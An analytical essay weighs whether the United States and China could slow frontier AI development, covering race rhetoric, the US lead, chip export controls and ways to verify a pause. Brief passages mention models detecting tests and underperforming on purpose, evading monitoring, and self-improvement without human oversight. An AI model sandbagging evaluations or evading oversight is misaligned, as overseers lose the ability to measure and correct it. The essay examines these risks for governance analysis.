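American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, when China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used the fear to their advantage. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

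Companies later used the race argument to oppose safety rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Companies have also used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic thinks the United States will stay ahead by denying China advanced chips, while Nvidia thinks it will stay ahead by selling Nvidia chips worldwide.

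Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to gain speed. Abiri sets aside the question of whether there is a race and asks whether this trade would make a country safer. It would have to deliver three things:

- **A lasting lead.** Abiri replies that the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
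- **Faster innovation.** Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
- **Better security.** Abiri replies that weaker rules make it easier for adversaries and terrorists to use AI for propaganda or biological weapons, and harder for anyone to control more advanced systems.

The reply about security is the most convincing, because a company's safeguards protect people whether or not its country is ahead. The shrinking gap supports Abiri's argument less than it seems to. If leads last only a few months, gaining one isn't worth giving up safety, but a delay of a few months might also be enough to lose one. A gap in scores also doesn't measure how many months one country is behind the other. Much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. One review in that literature found that such rules had little effect on competitiveness,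 but this is weak evidence about a rule that makes an AI company postpone a training run.

### Whether the story creates the race

Some critics go further and argue that the race is largely an American invention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world "the most dangerous fiction". He considers it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this conclusion and largely share it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

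These accounts are not independent. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, and Rendall and colleagues also cite that paper. Transformer discloses that its main funder supported two of the research centres that shaped President Biden's policy on China.

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. As Mateusz notes, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

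A false belief that two countries are racing can become true by setting off a security dilemma, in which each side takes the other's precautions as proof that it is racing. The best evidence of this comes from chips. According to Chan, two rounds of American restrictions, under Trump and then Biden, pushed China's chip programme "into high gear". Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. American policy has also made it harder for people in China to argue for caution. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the new AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", had this effect.

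Rendall and colleagues think provoking China would put the United States at risk of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of superintelligence. They also describe how a war might start, which the payoff models mostly leave out. Governments can't measure AI capability as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might have secretly broken into the other's military networks, leaving its opponent overconfident. And a government that fears a sudden attack might let AI make some decisions about nuclear weapons, because people would be too slow.

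Taiwan makes these dangers worse because it manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that if Beijing thought American companies were about to reach AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge some reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. But the first reason gets weaker as AI improves.

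People with a financial interest in the race can still be right about it. Nvidia and defence contractors may profit, but chips are still important and China's army is still interested in AI. The timing also counts against the idea that lobbying created the rivalry. China set out in 2014 to become a world leader in chips by 2030, and the American lobbying that Transformer describes started after China announced its 2017 plan. Those plans were not about superintelligence, though. The evidence fits a real rivalry over technology and power, which American companies and officials then described too early and too confidently as a race to superintelligence.

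If that is right, changing how Americans talk would not end the rivalry, but American policy could still make a race to superintelligence more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that each country publish what it learns about alignment, even without an agreement, since neither benefits if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The main difficulty is that some alignment research also makes models more useful, so a government may not want to share it.

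### Technologies that states gave up

In "Let's think about slowing down AI" (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace challenges the common assumption that somebody will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. Her examples of technologies that people have slowed or abandoned include nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. She finds the genetic modification of people especially interesting because countries have mostly left it alone without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive.

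*Germline editing* changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The United States has blocked clinical trials since 2015 by forbidding its drug regulator to consider them. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it.

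The United States and China have both held back from editing human embryos without a treaty or inspections. But they have given up little by doing so. The technique is still risky, and few patients need it. Any advantage from "enhanced" children would take at least twenty years to appear, so a country that discovered a secret programme would have plenty of time to respond. Some American start-ups have recently raised money for research on editing embryos, and restraint may become harder as the technology improves.

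Biological weapons are a closer comparison because rival armies wanted them. The United States developed them from the 1940s until 1969, when President Nixon ended the programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country that already had nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would help poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Most countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons but has no inspection system.

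The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many of them at institutes that posed as civilian research centres. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped their own.

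Both cases differ from AI in important ways:

| | Germline editing | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Almost none for decades | Limited for a nuclear power | High and rising |
| Profit | Small so far | None | Potentially enormous |
| Ease of detection | Hard to spot in a single clinic | Hard, because the work resembles vaccine research | Large data centres are easy to see, but their work is not |
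| What a cheat could gain | Very little | A terrible weapon, but not dominance | Possibly a decisive advantage |

The Soviet case is a strong argument against relying on promises alone. For about seventeen years, the Soviet Union broke a major treaty banning biological weapons, and its rivals did not know the extent of it. Yet the United States doesn't seem to have lost much by complying, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Mateusz points out that some people expect AI to give its owner complete world domination, which nobody expects of biological weapons. If they are right, being cheated over AI could be disastrous.

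AI's military value and profits also make restraint much harder than in either of these cases. But that value and those profits come mostly from systems that people can control. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be more like a germ that might infect the army that released it. If both governments saw it that way, they could give it up out of self-interest, as Nixon gave up biological weapons, and still use AI in factories and armies. These precedents therefore suggest that a ban on the most dangerous systems is more achievable than a general slowdown of AI.

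### A close race and the case for a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States has less reason to race if China is catching up, although people usually draw the opposite conclusion. Their Lawfare essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, was published after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. Someone with a lead of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two people at the starting line would do better to call the race off.

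The payoffs in the earlier worked example give the same result. If winning is worth 10, losing −10 and mutual restraint 3, a state should prefer a race to a truce only if it is more than 65% likely to win, even with no risk of catastrophe. In an even race, each state has a 50% chance of winning, so both should prefer the truce.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race has "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. A model that is 5% better might bring a 5% advantage, and one that is 10% better a 20% advantage. They reply that momentum gives a country a reason to race if it has a large lead, but not if the two countries are level. The first steps ahead are worth the least, and the other side can match them.

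Goldstein and Salib's argument explains why a truce would be more valuable in a close race, but not why either side would keep it. When the two countries are nearly level, either could quickly take the lead by continuing while the other paused. Their solution is a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. Both countries would share its profits and control, and would receive its most powerful systems at the same time. As long as the laboratory was ahead of everyone else, neither country would need to know about every smaller project. But because the laboratory would have to stay ahead, it might do more to prevent one country from dominating the other than to slow AI down.

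### Which premises the objections attack

Arbel and Tokson, as well as Abiri, dispute the premise that a lead in AI could last long enough to matter. Chan's evidence about China's aims weakens the prediction that neither government will slow down first, because that prediction assumes that both are trying to reach superintelligence as fast as they can. The prediction is also weaker if talk of a race creates one, since China's behaviour would then be partly a response to American policy. Germline editing and Nixon's decision are counterexamples to the broader belief that states never give up a useful technology while a rival might pursue it.

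Rendall and colleagues reject the advice that the United States should keep racing, since they think a race could be worse than the Chinese lead it is meant to prevent. Goldstein and Salib also reject it, even though they grant for the sake of argument that the winner could dominate the loser.

None of these critics denies that advanced AI would give a country great military and economic power. They also do little to weaken the premise that neither country can be sure the other has stopped. The Soviet weapons programme is a good reason to take that premise seriously.

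## How far ahead the United States is, and how much slowing that allows

The United States could slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts, even if it can't be sure that China has stopped. Current estimates of the US lead in AI models range from about three to ten months.

Most of these estimates compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with *closed* models, which companies keep on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them roughly measures the gap between the countries.

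*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a general index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so by this measure China was about three months behind.

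That figure depends partly on the date. The lag was only 52 days when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and 64 days when it published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other tests show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

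| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General benchmarks, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

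The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers train on similar questions. The three-month estimate is therefore probably too short for unfamiliar work. But a model months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

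### Unreleased, copied and stolen models

All these figures leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's loss figures include an internal model from November that predicts text better than the released models on the list. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. The true American lead is probably longer than the public one, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Copying by distillation also makes the gap hard to interpret, because a distilled model may score almost as well as the American model it imitates even if its developer couldn't have reached that level alone. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) describes how accusations of copying grew in the autumn, when Chinese companies released no major models for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences. Moonshot replied that the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 came from its own design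 work. 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro then improved despite the new defences. This is good evidence that Chinese progress doesn't come entirely from copying, but it doesn't show how much copying has helped.

A lead in computing power is harder to lose than a lead in models. Stealing a model's weights could end a lead in models overnight, but the thief would still need chips to run the model for many users and to train its successor.

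### The lead in computing power

The United States appears to lead China by much more in compute than in models. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the compute lead at about tenfold and estimates that it is worth one to two years of progress. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply a lead of about fivefold, but they cover only GPU clusters.

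Alexander also cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with large legal sales of advanced chips to China.

China's own chips are improving, but few people expect them to close the gap soon. Alexander thinks catching up will take a decade or more. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

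The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, not the one to two years that the US lead in compute would suggest. Some of the American lead may be in unreleased models. American companies also use a lot of their compute to serve customers, and Chinese companies have learned from American research and rented American chips abroad. Alexander's conversion from compute to time may also overstate the lead. Until the difference between the two figures is explained, planning a slowdown around the longer one would be risky.

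### Export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than the company's Blackwell chips. The government reviews each sale, takes 25% of the price and limits total H200 sales to China to half of what American customers buy.

The first H200s reached Chinese companies in August 2026. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer could have up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s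 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. The rules covered shipping chips to China, but not using chips in a Malaysian data centre from China over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms. American officials suspect Megaspeed of also diverting chips to China, which it denies.

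A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main changes:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China.
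- "Large" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H200 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, far fewer than companies use to train a frontier model.
- Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because of the risk that chips will be diverted.

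Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require sellers to track exported chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chip-making machines. By 9 December, all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

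### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the United States leads by L months, meaning that China would need L months at its current pace to reach today's American level. The United States then slows to a fraction f of China's pace. Each month, China advances by one month's worth of progress and the United States by f, so the lead shrinks by 1 − f. It runs out after

L ÷ (1 − f) months

| Lead | Complete pause (f = 0) | Half pace (f = 0.5) | Four-fifths pace (f = 0.8) |
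|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |

A country that slows down alone can delay its own progress by at most the length of its lead before its rival catches up. A gentler slowdown can last longer, but the total delay is the same. With a three-month lead, the United States could work at half pace for six months, making three months' progress and falling three months behind where it would have been. At four-fifths pace, the lead would last fifteen months, and the delay would again be three months. If the United States wanted to keep some of its lead, the maximum delay would be shorter.

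Dario Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two. By public estimates, the US lead is too short for the United States to gain that much time alone and stay ahead. It would need a longer lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement with China. This helps explain why his proposal includes both tighter chip controls and eventual coordination with authoritarian governments.

This calculation leaves out several things that could matter a lot:

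- **China might slow down too.** If Chinese companies had less to copy, or fewer chips, their pace might fall to 80% of what it was. A three-month lead at half the original pace would then last 3 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 10 months instead of six.
- **Progress may not be steady.** If AI began to accelerate its own development, the last few months of a lead could be worth far more than the first few.
- **The United States could prepare to speed up again.** It could keep building data centres during a slowdown and use them to recover some of the lost ground.
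- **The lead belongs to whichever American company is ahead.** If only one company slows down, the country may lose little or nothing.

The result also depends on L, which is uncertain by a factor of two or three. If American leaders believed their lead was seven months when it was really three, and planned to slow to half pace for fourteen months, China would catch up after six.

### The cost of rules and the cost of a pause

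Alexander argues that the safety rules under discussion in late 2025 would cost far too little to make the United States lose the race. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly required large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they found. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests models, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so he assumed similar work would cost a company $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion or more, at least a thousand times as much.

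People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for likely future rules, such as outside audits and technology to check where chips are. A 2% increase in costs would reduce a tenfold lead in compute to about 9.8-fold.

His figures can be converted into time. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 12 to 24 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then a change in the ratio costs

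log₁₀(old ratio ÷ new ratio) × 12 to 24 months

| Change | Compute lead | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | From 10 times to 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| Ten sets of rules that each add 10% | From 10 times to 5 | 4–7 months |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | From 10 times to 2 | 8–17 months |

The middle row is a pessimistic case that Alexander raises, and it would cause a delay about as long as the whole measured US lead in models. But he is right that the rules proposed so far were much milder, and that selling advanced chips to China could shrink that lead far more. He finds it inconsistent that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, have supported those sales.

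He also thinks safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and better chip tracking would make smuggling harder. He is more worried about rules on how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI decisions for discrimination every year. Such rules could slow adoption, where he expects China to compete hardest.

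The best objection to Alexander's estimate is that time may be scarcer than money. A company that spends billions on training can easily afford an extra 2%, but it can't recover a lost month. A rule that made it wait four weeks for an outside evaluator before starting its next training run might cost very little and still use up almost a third of a three-month lead. The 1% figure includes some delay, but it was an informal estimate for rules that mostly required tests and disclosure, so it is of little use for judging the limits on the rate of progress that company leaders have discussed since September 2026.

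A pause shortens the lead by a month for every month it lasts, however little money it costs. Alexander's estimate therefore can't show that the United States could pause alone for a long time without losing its lead, and he doesn't use it that way. A year-long unilateral pause would probably use up the American lead, but that is no reason to oppose a rule that shortens the lead by a few days.

### Superintelligence and chip policy

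How much the lead matters, and so how strictly to guard it, depends on what people expect AI to become. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that strict chip controls made sense if delaying China by a few years would let the United States reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is not close, the controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese chipmakers. The controls also seem less effective than their supporters hoped, since the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely with domestic chips.

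Brookings believed that AI progress had levelled off. Evidence since then, including faster falls in pretraining loss and the proofs in mathematics, strongly suggests that it had not. Even so, Brookings was right that someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has good reason to care more about chip sales and less about a lead of a few months.

If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing towards it, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman would instead tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as the government can enforce them. Chips are the part of the American lead that China finds hardest to copy or steal, and every chip Nvidia sells to China is one that an American company can't use. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, add that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting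 loopholes that China exploits.

Supporters of sales reply that Chinese companies will have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones. Alexander doubts this because China wants to be self-sufficient whatever the United States does. He seems to be right, since Beijing kept limiting imports even when Washington allowed them, leaving 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong. Because of those limits, permission to sell H200s also seems to have helped China less so far than its critics feared.

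Strict controls can also make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, because a longer lead gives it more time for safety work. But the controls add to Chinese distrust of the United States, which may make it harder for the two countries to agree to slow down together.

People who expect AI to level off can't easily use China as an argument against slowing it. If a lead of a few months isn't worth protecting with chip controls, losing it to a slowdown wouldn't be a disaster. They may still oppose a slowdown because it would delay useful products, but that objection doesn't depend on China.

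## Whether a mutual slowdown could be checked and would last

The American lead over China is probably too short for the United States to slow down on its own for a year or two. A slowdown that long would need China's agreement, and each government would have to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond.

The most ambitious proposal for a mutual slowdown is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't present it as a prediction.

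### What an agreement could limit

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, is the easiest quantity to define, but better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心. A cap of 10²⁶, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53, would have allowed most of them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap has to fall by two-thirds each year to hold capability steady.

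A cap on training runs also leaves companies free to keep improving their algorithms. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that these unused improvements, a "software overhang", could cause a sudden jump when training resumes, or that China could steal them in the meantime. Lifland would instead limit the total compute a company uses for AI research, including small experiments.

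Measured capability is closer to what people fear, but a model can't be tested until it has been trained, and a country can withhold a secret model from testing. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or the model might detect a test and perform below its ability.

An agreement could also restrict how much AI research AI does by itself, which may be the most useful limit and the hardest to check. Kaplan considers recursive self-improvement without human oversight the main thing to avoid. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI carries out, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders can't see the first two without reading internal records, and people can reasonably disagree about when an AI is "leading" a project.

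### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November Pachocki proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which they would agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

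Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. METR calculated that loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, released models would reach 0.70 less than five months after Astra, which leaves little time to agree on a limit.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers it a much better basis for pacing for this reason. But companies' figures aren't comparable yet. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more fragments than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per fragment. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 fragments and the other into 130, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69,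 and only the second appears to have entered Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this if every company used the same text and nobody had trained on it.

Kaplan raises three other objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises:

- Loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
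- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, at almost no cost.
- Developers would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's further point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, which is the same overhang Lifland describes.

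The objection about reinforcement learning is very strong, because a cap on loss at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over almost three years. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This approach seems right for companies that already let auditors in. Between rival states, however, measuring a model helps only if inspectors know it exists, so an agreement would still need a way to track the chips.

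### Finding the chips and checking their work

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two governments could order these companies to supply only licensed customers, then send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in huge data centres, and sales records would help locate the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

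The missing 1.5% could still matter. Suppose the world had 20 million advanced chips, so that 300,000 were missing. A chip like the H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The missing chips could then complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (300,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or about ten days.

Even 10,000 chips could do it in under ten months. A secret project would also need compute for experiments, and chips scattered across many sites are poorly suited to one large run. But a count that finds nearly every chip doesn't rule out a dangerous project, so a government would want other sources of evidence too:

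| Method | What it can show | What it misses | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much compute a country has | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Military purchases |
| Data-centre inspection | What the declared chips are doing | Undeclared sites and mislabelled work | Research methods, customers' data, model weights |
| Power use | Large sites, and whether they are running | Small sites, and whether chips are training models or serving customers | Activity at other facilities |
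| Reports from chips | Where a chip is, and perhaps its workload | Older chips and ones that somebody has tampered with | Locations and work records |
| Human sources | Secret projects and their purpose | Projects with few staff | The source's identity |

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes unilateral methods from bilateral ones. A country can watch power use by satellite and recruit informants without its rival's permission, but it needs consent to inspect data centres. Satellites are good at finding the largest sites, since 100,000 advanced chips and their cooling use roughly 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes do.

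Chips could report their location by replying to a signal from a trusted computer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Chips could also keep signed records of their work. But the owner has physical possession of the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it.

Human sources are the best hope of finding a project that avoids all the technical checks. A frontier project has usually needed hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might talk. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long it can take for someone to come forward, and a project in which AI did most of the research would have fewer people who could defect.

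Inspecting the declared chips is a separate problem, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a method for it. A company logs the chip time each job uses, along with details such as who started the job and which code it ran. It sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, a company that normally uses 66% of its compute for capability research cuts that share to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers.

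Dean and Larsen admit that this basic method could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have much stronger reasons to cheat. They believe extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error is tolerable for pacing, where a company that reported using 20% of its compute for research might really be using 26%. The error is much worse for a complete pause, because if quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, a company that hid 6% would still progress at about 30% of its normal speed.

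The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would be fairly easy to check, because an idle data centre uses little power, but it would take away AI services people already use. Better tools would let data centres keep running during a pause, which would make a treaty much easier to accept.

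### What inspections give away

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as a form of cooperation between potential enemies. Two countries can prepare to fight each other and still both want to avoid an accidental war or a ruinously expensive arms race. To cooperate, they need terms that each can check.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also show a rival where a country's weapons are and how to defeat them. If less intrusive inspections would miss cheating, there may be no level of inspection that both sides can accept.

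AI companies already face a version of this problem. Anthropic removed key evidence from METR's report on the company's research, on the grounds that the information could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions. An American company and an American non-profit can accept that arrangement, but it's hard to think of an inspector whom the US and Chinese governments would both trust in the same way.

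Plan A proposes making more research public so that inspectors have less to steal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But everyone else could read the research too, including governments outside the agreement.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that enemies can sometimes check each other's compliance with an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors monitored compliance, and some American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, part of which closely resembled part of the banned SS-20. The Americans installed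 an X-ray machine that showed enough of each container's contents to tell the two missiles apart, but little else.

The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Because this dispute came after the inspections had ended, it suggests that an agreement needs inspections for as long as it lasts.

AI would be harder to inspect than missiles in several ways. Possessing an SS-20 missile was itself a violation, but the same chip can be used legally to serve customers or illegally to train a model. The Soviet Union would have needed years to rebuild its missiles, while a company that paused AI development could resume within days. Inspectors would also have to enter private businesses that hold millions of customers' data. But AI chips come from a handful of factories, and large data centres are much harder to hide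 than missiles on trucks.

No one has yet built an AI equivalent of the Votkinsk X-ray machine, a device that could confirm that a chip isn't training a forbidden model without revealing what the chip is doing instead.

### How much time there is to respond

Finding a violation is only useful if the other side can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a response would remain possible. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop capability research but continue safety research, and the follower may secretly restart.

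In Gan's model, a follower that cheats makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing work. This learning closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A unilateral pause would therefore also lose the leader less ground than the simple calculation of a six-month lead suggests. But Gan chose the model's settings to match a 12-month estimate from the AI Futures Project, so the 12-month figure is an assumption.

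The time to respond then shrinks, even if both countries obey the agreement. Gan assumes that they keep building data centres and that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later in the pause therefore starts with more compute:

| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

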